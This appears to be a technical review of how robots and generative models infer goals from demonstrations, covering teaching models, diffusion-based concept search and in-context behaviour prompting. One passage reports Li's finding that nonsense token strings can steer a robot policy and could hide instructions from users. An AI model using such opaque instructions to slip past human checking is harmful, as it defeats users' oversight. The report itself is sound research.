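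Ho and colleagues model a teacher as someone who considers what an ordinary learner would conclude from each possible demonstration. In the simplest version, the teacher chooses a demonstration with probability proportional to the posterior probability the learner would then assign to the true goal. On the board with all four candidates, someone who picked diagonal cells at random would put the first square below the triangle half the time. A teacher following this model would do so 76% of the time, because a square there rules out both "above" and "diagonal and above".

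Such examples help even a learner that doesn't treat them as teaching. The experimenters gave the coloured-tile routes to a standard inverse reinforcement learning algorithm, which assumes that people are just doing the task. It recovered the true rewards more accurately from the teachers' routes than from the players'.

A learner that knows it is watching a teacher can in principle conclude more from the same examples. After seeing a single square at (1, −1), an ordinary learner gives "diagonal" a posterior of 0.75. A learner that assumes the teacher model above gives it 0.91, because someone teaching "anywhere" would have been more likely to choose a cell off the diagonals. What the teacher has not shown is also evidence. After three diagonal cells in the upper half, the learner that assumes a teacher is 98% sure of "diagonal and above", compared with 84% for the ordinary learner, because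 a teacher who meant "diagonal" would probably have shown a cell below the triangle by then.

With real people, this extra gain has been small. Ho, Cushman and colleagues (*Communication in Action*, 2020) showed the coloured-tile routes to new participants and asked which colours were safe. The odds of a correct answer were about 1.5 times higher when the route came from someone who had been teaching. Telling the viewers that the demonstrator was trying to communicate raised the odds by a factor of only 1.14. In a second experiment, about tiles that could make a player jump, the teachers' demonstrations more than doubled the odds of a correct answer, but telling the viewers about the teaching made no detectable difference.

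Knowing that someone is teaching may matter more when the action is ambiguous. The same paper discusses a 2012 experiment by Butler and Markman in which children saw an adult put a magnetic block on some paper clips. Four-year-olds who first heard "Look, watch this" later tried harder to pick up paper clips with similar, non-magnetic blocks than those who saw the adult do it silently or apparently by accident. Three-year-olds did not show this pattern.

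A learner can also go wrong by assuming that the demonstrator is teaching. In *Literal or Pedagogic Human?*, Milli and Dragan (2019) give the example of a robot that has to work out whether it may walk on the grass. It knows that the pavement is allowed, and it sees a person take the pavement. If grass is allowed, a person who is just walking somewhere takes either route half the time, so the robot should raise its belief that grass is forbidden from 1/2 to 2/3. But if grass were allowed, a teacher would have walked on it to show this. A robot that assumes the person is teaching therefore becomes certain that grass is forbidden, which is much too confident if the person was just walking somewhere.

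Milli and Dragan prove that this is the worse of the two possible mistakes. Their argument compares pairs of people and robots by how well they do together:

1. If the robot assumes that people are just doing the task, a person who teaches does at least as well with it as one who doesn't, because the point of teaching is to help that robot.
2. If the person is just doing the task, a robot that assumes so does at least as well as one that assumes teaching, because its assumption is correct.

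So a robot that mistakes a teacher for an ordinary person never does worse than one that makes the opposite mistake. The proof requires that the person's attempts to teach do not make things worse, and that the robot makes the best use of its assumption about the person.

The data from the coloured-tile experiment agreed with this ranking, except that even when people were trying to teach, the robot that expected teaching did slightly worse than the one that didn't. This difference was not statistically significant. Milli and Dragan suggest that people vary in how much they teach, and that this hurts the robot that expects teaching more because it makes the stronger assumption. Estimating how much each person was teaching did not help. They propose making robots easier for people to teach. This fits the results with human viewers, where most of the benefit came from the demonstrations.

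### Where the candidates come from

All these calculations require a list of goals and a prior for each. The prior can outweigh several examples. If the learner on the board had initially considered "above" four times as likely as each of the other two original goals, "above" would still lead "diagonal" by 0.66 to 0.32 after three examples. The fourth example would then rule out "above", because a goal that contradicts an example is eliminated however high its prior.

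The prior also has to keep the learner from just memorising the examples. The narrowest goal that fits the first three is "one of these three cells". The size principle alone favours it over "diagonal and above" by more than two to one, but a robot that adopted it could only copy what it had seen. People would consider such a goal odd unless they had a reason for it, so a sensible prior gives it very little weight. Baker and colleagues' model treats detours similarly. It can explain any path perfectly by adding enough stops, but it gives goals with extra stops a lower prior, so it infers a stop only when that stop explains a good deal of the path.

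One way to get a prior is to write it by hand. The Bayesian model in *Concept Generalization in Humans and Large Language Models* includes rules such as "even", "prime" and "multiples of" a number, and all 5,050 intervals between 1 and 100. A person can inspect the list and see why the model reached its answer. But the model can't infer a goal that nobody thought to include, and there are far more possible goals for household tasks than rules for numbers up to 100.

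Another way is meta-learning, in which a system trains on many related tasks to learn a new one from little data. *Supervised Reward Inference* (2025) trains a model to predict rewards directly from demonstrations, using other tasks with known rewards. The model then needs only a few demonstrations of a new task. The training demonstrations can contain people's usual mistakes, so nobody has to describe them with a formula such as the one with β. The guarantee holds only if the new demonstrations come from the same distribution as the training ones, including the same kinds of mistakes. Duan and colleagues' network, which was trained only on block stacking, also uses meta-learning.

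Large-scale pretraining offers a much wider range of candidate goals. *Rational Inverse Reasoning* (Zandonati, Lozano-Pérez and Kaelbling, 2025) uses a vision-language model, which takes images and text as input, to propose what a demonstrator might have wanted. Given one to three demonstrations, the model writes each proposal as a short program, such as one that puts all the utensils in a pot, upright and in order of size. A motion planner then scores the programs. A program scores well if the demonstrated actions would have been a sensible way to carry it out, and if it is specific enough to make those actions more likely than the alternative programs would, much as in the size principle. The vision-language model uses the scores to write better proposals, and the cycle repeats.

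With one demonstration, this system's success rate on new layouts and objects was 34 percentage points higher than that of systems without the scoring step. With three demonstrations, it was 28 points higher. The comparison systems also used a vision-language model for planning, so pretraining alone does not explain the improvement. But the system can only use the scores to choose among programs the model has written, and its planner can only pick up, move and place objects. If someone demonstrated how to pour, the system could not represent that goal, whatever its prior.

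## How can a trained generative model recover a new goal without being retrained?

A system that writes candidate goals as programs can infer only the goals that its programs can express. A generative model can instead represent candidate goals as lists of numbers. If it has learned to produce many kinds of behaviour, each from a different list, new lists may make it produce behaviours that nobody described to it. To recover a goal from demonstrations, a computer can search for the list that makes the model most likely to produce them. Netanyahu and colleagues, who ran the experiment with the diagonal layouts, call this inverse generative modelling. The model normally produces behaviour from a description, so the search runs in reverse, from behaviour to a list that can stand in for a description.

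### How a diffusion model produces behaviour

The generative model is a diffusion model, the kind many image generators use. During training, the computer mixes random numbers, called noise, into a real example, and a neural network learns to predict that noise. To make a new example, the computer starts with only noise and removes the predicted noise a little at a time until a clean example is left.

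Here, an example is a trajectory, τ, which is a sequence of states such as the positions of a gripper over time. A layout of shapes is a trajectory with only one state. The computer adds noise with the formula

xₜ = √ᾱₜ · τ + √(1 − ᾱₜ) · ε

where xₜ is the noisy trajectory and ε is the noise, drawn from a normal distribution. The step number t sets how much noise there is, because ᾱₜ falls from nearly 1 to nearly 0 as t rises.

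The network, f, receives the noisy trajectory and the step number, together with a concept vector c and the starting state s₀. Training adjusts the network's weights to make its average squared error as small as possible:

‖ε − f(xₜ, c, s₀, t)‖²

During this first training, c comes from a written description such as "circle right of square". A language model called T5 turns each description into a list of numbers.

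About one time in ten, the computer replaces c with a blank vector, ∅, which is T5's output for an empty sentence. The network therefore learns to predict noise both with and without a concept. This makes guidance possible, a way of strengthening the concept's influence when the model generates something. Writing f(c) for the prediction with the concept and f(∅) for the prediction without it, the guided prediction is

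f(∅) + ω · [f(c) − f(∅)]

The guidance weight ω sets how strongly the concept affects the prediction. At 0 the concept has no effect, at 1 it has the same effect as in training, and above 1 its effect is exaggerated. If the network predicts noise of 1.0 in one coordinate without the concept and 0.6 with it, a weight of 1.2 gives 1.0 + 1.2 × (0.6 − 1.0) = 0.52.

### Searching for the input

Now someone provides five diagonal layouts with no description. Netanyahu and colleagues freeze the network's weights, fill c with random numbers between 0 and 1, add noise to the layouts, and measure the network's error in predicting that noise. They then use backpropagation to calculate how to adjust each number in c to reduce the error, the same calculation that ordinary training uses to adjust the weights. After adjusting c, they repeat the process with fresh noise.

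The error depends on how well the vector matches the goal. Suppose the triangle is at (2, 2), the square is at (3, 3), and, for simplicity, only the square's height is noisy. With ᾱₜ = 0.64 and noise of 0.5, the noisy height is 0.8 × 3 + 0.6 × 0.5, or 2.7. In the training data, "square right of triangle" meant that the two shapes were roughly level. Given the vector for that relation, a well-trained network would estimate a clean height of about 2, so it would predict noise of (2.7 − 0.8 × 2) / 0.6, or 1.83, and its squared error would be 1.78. A vector that led it to estimate a height of 3 would give an error of zero.

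A vector representing "square at height 3" would fit this layout just as well, but it would fit the other four badly because the triangle is somewhere else in them. The search minimises the average error over all five layouts.

The full method searches for several vectors at once, c₁ to c_K, each with its own weight, ω₁ to ω_K. It minimises the average of

‖ε − f(∅) − Σₖ ωₖ · [f(cₖ) − f(∅)]‖²

where Σₖ means adding up the terms for all K vectors. Most of the experiments use two vectors. One search takes about one to two hours on a single graphics card.

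In Bayesian terms, this is a search for the goal with the highest likelihood, with the noise-prediction error standing in for a likelihood that is hard to calculate directly. There is no explicit prior, but what the network learned from other tasks acts as one, since a vector can only help if the network already produces something suitable in response. The search returns one answer rather than a probability for each candidate, so it does not show when two goals fit the demonstrations equally well.

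### Where the idea came from

The method adapts an image-generation technique called textual inversion. Gal, Alaluf and colleagues (2022) introduced it in *An Image is Worth One Word* to make a text-to-image model draw a particular object, such as someone's own teapot, from three to five photographs. Such a model first looks up a vector for each word in the prompt. They added a made-up word and gave it the vector of a rough description, such as "cat" or "sculpture". They then adjusted only that vector until the frozen model could reconstruct the photographs from prompts like "A photo of" followed by the new word. A user could then put the word in other prompts to ask for an oil painting of the teapot or a picture of it on the beach.

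Gal and colleagues also compared the learned word with human descriptions. Paid volunteers saw four photographs of each object and described it so that an artist could recreate it, in at most 12 words or at most 30. By automatic scores, pictures generated from these descriptions looked less like the object and matched the rest of the prompt less closely than pictures generated from the learned word. Viewers' rankings in two questionnaires, with 600 responses each, agreed with the scores. Some of the objects were hard to describe, including a mug decorated with skulls, but Gal and colleagues suspect that the model also tends to ignore parts of a long prompt, which would mean that some of the learned word's advantage came from being short.

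Textual inversion was weaker at reproducing exact shapes and relations. The model could combine two learned concepts in one picture but failed to place them side by side, perhaps because each set of photographs had shown only one. This is a serious limitation for goals such as "diagonal", which are relations between objects.

Liu, Du and colleagues (2023), in *Unsupervised Compositional Concepts Discovery with Text-to-Image Generative Models*, extended the search to several concepts at once. From a collection of unlabelled images, their method finds a shared set of vectors representing concepts such as art styles or kitchen lighting, and describes each image as a weighted sum of them. Netanyahu and colleagues adopted the weighted sum but used one set of weights for all the demonstrations of a task. They also had to account for starting states and behaviour that unfolds over time.

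### Using the learned concept

Once the search is over, the computer gives the vectors and weights to the frozen model like any other input, along with a new starting state, and the model generates a trajectory. The trajectory consists of states, so a separate step has to choose the actions. In the navigation experiment, the difference between the current state and the planned state five steps ahead sets the force on the agent. In the driving experiment, a planner simulates the possible actions and picks one that leads close to the planned next state without an immediate crash. The system then observes what happened and generates a new plan.

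To combine the learned concept with a known one, the computer adds another term to the sum. For jumping jacks combined with walking, this term is ω · [f(walk) − f(∅)], where "walk" stands for the vector that T5 made from the word. Both concepts then affect every step of the noise removal. Netanyahu and colleagues show generated motions that combine jumping jacks with walking, jumping and marching, but they did not score these motions. When they added known relations such as "circle right of square" to the learned "square diagonal to triangle", 80% of the generated layouts satisfied both.

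Adding predictions does not always combine concepts correctly. *Mechanisms of Projective Composition of Diffusion Models* (2025) analyses when it provably does, using examples such as drawing a particular dog in the style of an oil painting. Netanyahu and colleagues tested their combinations experimentally and have no comparable guarantee for trajectories.

### Results in five domains

Netanyahu and colleagues compared their method with several others given the same demonstrations. For behaviour cloning, they trained a network to predict the next state from a concept vector and the current state, then searched for the concept vector as they did in their own method. They also searched the inputs of a variational autoencoder, which learns to compress behaviours into a few numbers and rebuild them. They trained this model without the written descriptions. A third network took the demonstrations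 directly as input, without any search. In some domains they also gave their diffusion model a written description of the new goal.

| Domain | New goals | Demonstrations per goal | Inverse generative modelling | Comparisons |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Layouts of three shapes | Four diagonals and a circle | 5 | 82% correct | Behaviour cloning 67%, text 20%, autoencoder 8% |
| Navigation to one of two objects | Targets with a colour and a shape, such as "red bowl" | 5 | 73% moved towards the target | Text 63%, autoencoder 60%, demonstrations as input 57%, behaviour cloning 46% |
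| Human motion | Jumping jacks, chopping wood, breaststroke | 2 or 3 | 80% recognisable | Behaviour cloning 40%, autoencoder 27% |
| Simulated driving | Roundabout | 5 | 24% completed, 32% crashed | Autoencoder 24% and 48%, behaviour cloning 4% and 64%, demonstrations as input 0% and 16% |
| Real robot arm | Pushing an object on top of a book | 10 | 55% succeeded | Vector for pushing on the table 15% |

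The 82% layout result is an average over five goals. For the circle, the three shapes had to lie at equal intervals on a circle of radius 1.67, and only 44% of the layouts were correct, so the four diagonals must have averaged about 92%. The 82% is also the best result from five ways of setting the guidance weights. Weights learned during the search gave 77%, and the worst fixed weight gave 61%. The standard errors were 9 points for the diffusion model and 15 for behaviour cloning, so the gap between them is uncertain. Both methods did far better than the written description, which suggests that searching for the input mattered more here than using diffusion.

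In the navigation task, training covered colours and shapes separately, with goals such as "go to red object" and "go to bowl". The new targets combined the two, and the other object shared the target's colour or shape. A trajectory counted as correct if it ended nearer the target than it began. The two objects were on opposite sides of the agent, so going to one at random would have been correct about half the time. The 73% again came from the best guidance weight, and the other settings gave 63% to 67%, close to the result for text.

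The human motion model trained on 2,210 recordings of people, reduced to the positions of 14 joints. Five volunteers watched the generated motions and saw the name of the action each was supposed to show. They accepted the diffusion model's versions of the new actions in 12 of 15 judgements (80%) and chose them as the best in 11 of 15. Knowing the name probably made the motions easier to recognise. The new starting poses were also not entirely unfamiliar, because they were the last poses of the demonstrations.

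The driving model had trained on motorways, exits, merging lanes and left turns at intersections. At the roundabout, it had to take the second of four exits among four other cars. It completed 12 of 50 attempts and crashed in 16, even though the planner rejected actions that led directly to a crash. The autoencoder also completed 12 but crashed more often. The new concept made some successful crossings possible but did not solve the task.

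The robot arm was trained on 214 demonstrations of four tasks, including pushing a green circle to an orange triangle on the table. In the new task, both objects lay on a book. With the vectors learned from ten demonstrations, the arm succeeded in 11 of 20 trials. With the vector for ordinary pushing, it succeeded in only 3 and often pushed the book instead of the circle. The arm managed 18 of 20 trials of ordinary pushing, so the raised surface clearly made a difference. But the vector for ordinary pushing described the old task, and nobody tried one made from a sentence about pushing on a book. The experiment therefore shows that the ten demonstrations helped, but a description of the new task might have helped too.

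### Why two vectors worked better than one

Learning two vectors instead of one raised the average score in every test where Netanyahu and colleagues tried both:

| Test | One vector | Two vectors |
|---|---|---|
| New relations between shapes | 0.49 | 0.77 |
| Two known relations together | 0.28 | 0.75 |
| A new relation and a known one | 0.38 | 0.73 |
| Navigation from new starting positions | 0.54 | 0.67 |
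| Roundabout completed | 0.14 | 0.24 |

These figures use learned weights, so new relations score 0.77 here rather than 0.82. With only one vector, the jumping jacks no longer included raising and lowering both arms.

In contrast, Gal and colleagues found that, for images, giving an object two or three made-up words reproduced it no better than one word did and made it harder to edit. But they put all the words into one prompt. In the weighted sum, the network makes a separate prediction for each vector and the computer adds up their effects, so two vectors can change the result in ways that one input might not.

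Sometimes each vector stands for a part of the goal that a person could name, but not always. For a goal that combined "circle right of triangle" with "triangle right of square", one vector used alone produced the first relation 92% of the time, and the other produced the second 64% of the time. For "square right of circle" with "triangle above circle", one vector alone produced the two relations 90% and 60% of the time, while the other produced them only 14% and 2% of the time. Used together, these two vectors satisfied the whole goal in only 32% of layouts. Netanyahu and colleagues suggest that the weights may be the problem, since nothing in the search stops them from shrinking to zero or growing without limit.

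### Did the demonstrations beat language?

The gap between 82% and 20% on the new relations is weaker evidence than it seems that showing works better than describing. The written description reached the diffusion model only as a T5 vector, and the layout model had learned from just twelve descriptions. The description of a diagonal followed the pattern "A right and above diagonally to B". A person would understand it, but in the training data "right" had always described shapes that were roughly level, and "above" shapes roughly in the same column.

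The model had trouble even with familiar phrases. When Netanyahu and colleagues joined two known relations with "and", the model again produced correct layouts only 20% of the time, compared with 90% for the learned vectors. Much of this difference comes from the number of vectors, because the model received one from the text and two from the search. With a single learned vector, it scored 28% on these combinations, hardly better than with the text. On the new relations, a single learned vector scored 49%, well above the text's 20%. A fairer test of language would have given the model a separate T5 vector for each known relation and combined them through guidance, but Netanyahu and colleagues do not report such a test.

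The diffusion model could draw diagonals, because it did so once it had the right vectors. The failure was in converting the sentence into an input the model could use. With more varied descriptions in training, or a better language component, the same sentence might have been enough.

Li (2025), in *VLAs are Confined yet Capable of Generalizing to Novel Instructions*, found a similar problem in pi0, a vision-language-action model. The model had learned to put cream cheese in a bowl and to put the bowl on top of a cabinet, but failed when told to put the cream cheese on top of the cabinet. On 20 such recombined tasks, it succeeded 9% of the time with written instructions. When Li altered its internal activity to shift gradually from one known task to another, it succeeded 83% of the time. The model already had the necessary movements, but written instructions alone, though clear and complete,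 rarely got it to combine them.

Few of the new goals in Netanyahu and colleagues' experiments were hard to put into words. Jumping jacks, breaststroke and roundabouts have names, and "red bowl" is a two-word description. The difficulty was that the goals were new to the model. When it received the words "jumping jacks", the figure drifted into walking because the model had never trained on jumping jacks. The one-of-a-kind objects in the textual inversion experiment are a better test of learning things that people struggle to describe.

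Turning a learned vector back into words has been difficult. *Your Model Already Knows Don't Teach It, Learn to Ask It* (2026) describes learning one to three extra input vectors to help a frozen vision-language model find objects in specialised images, such as aerial photographs. With the vectors in place, the model described the objects, and the experimenters condensed its descriptions into a written instruction. On a scale of 0 to 100 for detection accuracy, the vectors scored 14.7 and the instruction 12.5. An instruction produced the same way without the vectors scored 12.2, so the text retained very little of the vectors' benefit.

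Li also converted pi0's internal vectors into strings of word fragments. The strings made no sense to people, but the robot given them as instructions completed the corresponding tasks about 70% of the time. A text instruction can therefore work without describing the task in a way anyone could check, and Li warns that such strings could hide instructions from users.

### Later methods for video

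Researchers who tried to learn movements this way found that one made-up word was often not enough. *LEAD* (2024) applies textual inversion to human motion and reports that simply minimising the difference between the generated and demonstrated motion gave unsatisfactory results. *Reenact Anything* (2024) uses a single reference video and replaces the image vector that a frozen video model normally receives with several learned vectors per frame, to capture how the movement changes over time.

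It also helps to separate the movement from whoever performs it. *SynMotion* (2025) reports that word-level inversion failed when applied directly to video, and uses one learned vector for the subject and another for the motion. Even then, the generated movements were too small and lacked the dynamics of the originals. *SynMotion* therefore also trains an adapter, a small set of extra layers added to the frozen model, which means the system no longer learns the goal through its input alone.

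A search for every new example is slow, and two systems from 2026 reduce or remove it:

- *CoSMo* (2026) trains an encoder that turns a video directly into a short motion code. The code stores the motion as a sum of slower and faster waves, which the system can stretch over a video of any length. The video model stays frozen, but it too has trained adapters.
- *Meta Inverse Prompting for Video Generative Models* (2026) still searches for each video, but it first learns a common starting prompt from many others. It recovers a text prompt, which a user can then edit to change the video.

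*Test-Time Compositional Generalization in Diffusion Models via Concept Discovery* (2026) finds concepts inside a trained diffusion model by looking for peaks in the probability the model assigns to images at different levels of noise. The method needs no labels or extra training to find these concepts, and it can combine them. So far the tests have used coloured digits and photographs of faces, not behaviour.

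### Later methods for robots

Robot policies output actions, so a suitable input can change what the robot does without a separate planner. *MAP-VLA* (Li, Guo and colleagues, 2025) learns a different set of input vectors for each stage of a long task. It identifies key moments in the demonstrations, such as a grasp or a change of direction, and cuts the recordings halfway between them, so each stage contains one key moment. It then searches for the vectors that best help a frozen pi0 predict the recorded actions in each stage. During a task, the system chooses which vectors to use by comparing the robot's recent movements with the recordings. This raised success on LIBERO-Long, a set of ten long simulated tasks, from 76.4% to 83.4%. The vectors came from demonstrations on which the policy had already trained, so they improved its performance on known tasks but did not teach it new ones.

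*Your Model Already Knows Don't Teach It, Learn to Ask It* comes closer to the original problem. The experimenters chose three simulated kitchen tasks and used ten demonstrations of each to learn input vectors for a frozen pi0.5. For comparison, they also used LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that trains small additions to a model's weights:

| Task | Unchanged policy | Learned vectors | Best LoRA version |
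|---|---|---|---|
| Move an object from counter to cabinet | 5.0% | 23.3% | 26.7% |
| Turn on a tap | 5.0% | 31.7% | 26.7% |
| Open a drawer | 30.0% | 21.7% | 78.3% |

Each figure comes from 60 trials, so the differences between the vectors and LoRA on the first two tasks amount to two or three trials. The vectors contained about 49,000 numbers, while LoRA trained 20 to 26 million. On the cabinet task, the robot succeeded in 1.7% of trials when the experimenters added vectors only to the part of the policy that handles images and language, and in 23.3% when they also added vectors to the part that generates the actions.

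The learned vectors made the robot worse on the drawer task, even though they fitted the ten demonstrations as closely as on the other tasks. A low error in the search therefore didn't mean the robot would perform well. The experimenters think that the vectors, which were the same in every situation, replaced a skill the policy already had with a narrow copy of the ten examples. Stopping the search early raised success to 45%, still far below LoRA.

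Task vectors can also be calculated directly. Li's method for pi0 averages the policy's internal activity on the words of the instruction over 20 demonstrations. When the robot received a blank instruction, its success rate on three sets of familiar tasks was 16% to 28%. Adding the average back raised it to between 81% and 94%. But Li could calculate these averages only for tasks the policy had already learned. New goals came from blending them, which works when someone already knows which two tasks to combine and roughly when to switch between them.

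*BFM-Zero* (Li, Luo et al., 2025) trains a humanoid robot's policy alongside a network, B, that converts a body pose into a task vector. To reach a pose s, the robot uses B(s). To follow a movement, it adds up the vectors for the next few poses and updates the sum as it moves. When the result is not good enough, the system tries many similar vectors in a simulator, keeps those with the highest scores, and repeats, without changing either network. This search needs a score for success as well as a demonstration. *Task Tokens* (Vainshtein, Rimon et al., 2025) uses scores from the start, training a small encoder to give an unchanged humanoid model an extra input that earns more reward.

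### When the goal is out of reach

All these methods assume that the frozen model can already produce the behaviour, or something close to it. Netanyahu and colleagues acknowledge this as a limitation of their method, saying that a new concept has to lie within the landscape of the concepts the model trained on. When they mapped the learned vectors, most were fairly close to the training vectors, even for relations that the training descriptions did not cover. They suspect that the circle did so badly because it was too far from anything in the training data. But they have no theory of which goals a given model can reach, so each new goal has to be tested.

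A search can fail even when the demonstrations contain enough information. In the object-detection experiments, ten labelled images from each medical dataset barely helped the general vision-language model, which averaged no more than 1.0 out of 100 whether the experimenters learned input vectors or used LoRA. A specialist object detector reached 35.3 after fine-tuning on the same images. The experimenters conclude that the general model lacked the necessary medical knowledge. They suggest running a short search for input vectors as a test. If the score starts near zero and barely improves, the model probably needs much more training, or the task needs a different model.

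## How can a robot take its goal from a demonstration placed in its prompt?

Searching for a concept vector can take an hour or two for each new task. It is quicker to give the policy the demonstration itself as input, alongside the robot's current camera images. This requires no search or changes to the policy's weights, so the robot can start immediately. But the policy must be able to turn a recording of one scene into actions in another, and roboticists disagree about where that ability comes from.

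Patel, Pekarek and colleagues (2026), in *What Enables In-Context Behavior Prompting for Manipulation?*, call a single demonstration placed in a robot's prompt a behaviour prompt. It consists of camera images, arm and gripper positions, and actions, all in the form the robot uses. A person can record one without a robot by doing the task using a handheld gripper with an iPhone mounted on it.

### From a recording to an action

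Patel and colleagues' system first cuts the demonstration into chunks, each containing one image, one arm position and all the actions up to the next image. At one image and ten actions per second, a 15-second recording would become 15 chunks with ten actions each. A neural network then condenses each chunk into one list of numbers, called a token. It does this once, before the robot moves.

Each time the policy has to choose actions, it compares the current camera image and arm position with every chunk. This operation is called attention. The comparison gives chunk i a score sᵢ, and the scores determine how much weight each chunk gets:

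wᵢ = exp(sᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(sⱼ)

If three chunks score 2, 0 and 0, the first gets a weight of 0.79 and the others about 0.11 each. The policy uses these weights to add up the information in the chunks, so most of it comes from the first. The sum and the current observation then go into a diffusion model, which generates the next few actions. The robot carries them out, takes a new image and repeats the process. The scores change as the scene changes, so the policy draws on different parts of the demonstration over time.

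Patel and colleagues recorded these weights while the policy copied drawings. The largest weights moved steadily along the demonstration as the drawing progressed. When they erased the last three seconds of drawing, the largest weights jumped back from chunk 11 to chunk 7, which matched what was left on the board, and then moved forward again. In tasks with household objects, the largest weights jumped between events such as grasps and placements. The policy therefore seems to use the demonstration as a series of small goals, looking up the next one as it goes.

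### Training with pairs

Patel and colleagues teach the policy to use a demonstration by training it with behaviour cloning and giving it one demonstration as an extra input, the prompt. The policy learns to predict the actions in other demonstrations of the same task, where the objects are in different places.

In the board example, a policy that repeated the prompt would set the square down at (2, 2) and get a large error when the square went to (4, 4) in the other recording. To do well over many such pairs of recordings, a policy has to adapt the prompt to the new positions. Nobody has to mark which moments or places in the two recordings correspond.

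Duan and colleagues used the same kind of pairing in 2017 to train their block-stacking network. Instant Policy, a later system by Vitalis Vosylius and Edward Johns, trained on demonstrations generated in simulation and represented each one as a graph. Paxton (2026), in *In-Context Learning Results Hint at a "GPT Moment" for Robotics*, describes it as able to do many pick-and-place tasks but limited in what else it could do. Another system, ICRT, used raw recordings from a real robot. Its training data covered 29 tasks built from six basic movements.

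Pairing works only if the policy needs the prompt to choose its actions. Huang, Li and colleagues (2026) point out in their survey, *In-Context Learning for Robots*, that if the current scene alone determines every action, a policy can fit its training data without using the demonstration. For example, if the task in every training scene with a drawer is to open it, the policy could learn to open any drawer it sees, whatever the demonstration shows. The data must therefore also include scenes that look alike but call for different actions.

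How people pair the training recordings also limits what a user can later convey with a demonstration. Huang and colleagues give the example of pairing all recordings labelled "put the object away". The policy may learn that the destination matters but the grasp and the route do not, because these differ within the pairs. Patel and colleagues note that if a robot is to copy the particular grasp it sees, recordings with different grasps must count as different tasks.

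### How many tasks does the training need?

Patel and colleagues tested their policy on drawing because a blank board gives no clue about what to draw. They generated 2,000 simulated drawings from lines, curves and ovals, with five demonstrations of each at different board angles. For the test, a person made 50 new drawings with a mouse. The policy received one demonstration of each and had to reproduce the drawing with the board at another angle. They measured error by the Chamfer distance, roughly the average distance from a point on one drawing to the nearest point on the other.

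The policy's average error on the new drawings was 3.43 pixels. A similar policy that received only a picture of the finished drawing did well on drawings from its training data, but its error on new ones was about five times as large. On a real arm holding a marker, the error on new drawings was 47.9% lower with the demonstration than with the picture. That figure probably understates the advantage, because the picture-only policy often scribbled over roughly the right area and so got a moderate score for drawings that looked nothing like the target.

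ICRT had an error of 5.07 pixels in simulation. Most of the difference in error between ICRT and Patel and colleagues' policy came from how the two systems generate actions, since the policy had an error of 4.84 pixels when the researchers replaced its diffusion model with ICRT's simpler method.

The variety of training tasks mattered more than the number of demonstrations of each. Huang and colleagues give the results for three ways of dividing 10,000 demonstrations:

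| Drawings in training | Demonstrations of each | Error on new drawings (pixels) |
|---|---|---|
| 500 | 20 | 9.5 |
| 1,000 | 10 | 5.1 |
| 2,000 | 5 | 3.4 |

Patel and colleagues kept five demonstrations per drawing and varied the number of drawings. The error fell as the number of drawings increased to roughly 1,000. A policy trained only on simple drawings, with one to three parts, copied complex ones poorly.

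A few hundred tasks were enough for simulated household objects. In one test, the robot had to pick up one of two identical bowls and put it in one of nine places. Training had included every pick-up point and destination in the test, but not those combinations. The prompted policy's success rate was 13.2% higher than that of a similar policy given written instructions. In another test, the robot had to perform two familiar steps in a new sequence, and the prompted policy's advantage was 10.7%. That advantage grew to 20.8% when the training data no longer included the second step performed on its own after the first was already complete.

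In an experiment with only three tasks, a policy prompted with a demonstration did worse than one given the task in words. Patel and colleagues trained policies to fold a sweater's left sleeve, fold its right sleeve, or fold it from the bottom up, using about 150 demonstrations of each task and about 1,000 recordings of corrections. Out of 25 trials per task, the policy given words succeeded in 24, 25 and 25, and the prompted policy succeeded in 19, 25 and 15. In six of its ten failures on the bottom-up fold, the prompted policy folded the right sleeve instead. In the other four, the right gripper correctly took hold of the bottom edge, but the left gripper then folded the left sleeve.

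The robot performed these wrong folds competently, so it was mainly choosing the wrong task. Patel and colleagues suspect that the prompts contained too much irrelevant variation. Recordings of the same fold differ in length and in how the sweater lies, details that a sentence describing the fold would leave out. With only three tasks, a policy can learn to rely on coincidences, such as a background that appeared more often with one fold. With thousands of tasks, such coincidences are less likely to predict the right action.

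### What the demonstration adds

Patel and colleagues also removed parts of the drawing prompts to see which mattered. The policy needed the images to find its place in the demonstration. Its copies of new drawings were less accurate when the prompt left out the actions or included images less often than once a second. The recorded cursor position added nothing because the images already showed it. Small flaws in the demonstration raised the error modestly, from 3.43 pixels to 3.69 with shaky lines and to 4.26 with three added pauses.

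They name three kinds of information for which a demonstration is most useful:

- spatial or temporal structure, such as the path of a drawing
- preferences that are easier to show than to describe, such as a particular way to fold clothes
- the strategy for handling an object, such as the type of grasp

The experiments support the first of these well. The sweater test comes closest to the second, but the three folds had short, clear names, and words worked better than demonstrations. Patel and colleagues expect demonstrations to do better with many folding styles and many garments, but they have not tested this, or whether the robot would copy one grasp rather than another on the same object. In all their tests, the prompt showed the same kind of scene and the same objects the robot then had to handle, only in different positions.

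### Showing how hard to press

Two people may wipe a table along the same path, one lightly and the other firmly. The wipes can look much the same on video, and the recorded hand positions would be similar too. A word like "gently" is vague. A sentence could give the force in newtons, but the force changes throughout the wipe, and a policy would need training to follow such instructions.

*Contact Trajectory Prompting* (Nie, Zang and colleagues, 2026) puts the force itself into the prompt. Each of the robot's two fingertips has one sensor for force and twisting and another for the shape of the contact. The system keeps 128 moments from each demonstration. Half are evenly spaced, and the other half are those whose forces differ most from the moments already chosen, so that it does not miss a brief push. It compresses these moments into 16 tokens, which the policy attends to as the robot moves.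 Training again uses pairs of demonstrations of the same behaviour.

The training data for wiping contained demonstrations with light and heavy force but none with medium force. Nie and colleagues then prompted the robot with light, medium and heavy demonstrations that had similar movements and timing. The robot's average force followed the same order, so the policy could do more than choose between the two levels in its training data. When the prompt contained only positions, the three force curves overlapped, which shows that the policy had been using the recorded force.

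The robot's own touch readings were just as important. When the experimenters raised or lowered the object by two centimetres, the robot succeeded in 95.8% of trials if the policy could use the current readings, and in only 20.8% if it could not. Without them, the robot often failed to touch the surface at all.

The system succeeded in 78.7% of trials of wiping, turning and plugging in, across nine objects that were new to it, compared with 65.7% for Patel and colleagues' policy with the same sensor data added. The difference was small for plugging in connectors, at 61% to 56%. Each demonstration used the same object as the test, so the robot did not have to transfer the force from one object to another. The demonstrator also had to operate the robot remotely, through controls that vibrated with the force, so an ordinary video of a person doing the task could not have served as the prompt.

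### GEN-1.5

Generalist AI trained GEN-1.5 on continuous stretches of activity from places such as homes, warehouses and factories, not on pairs. The model has a 30-second memory, which always held a single stretch during training. To prompt the model, a user inserts a demonstration of 3 to 12 seconds into the memory, and the robot's latest observations fill the rest. Training never included the sudden jump this creates from the demonstration to the current scene.

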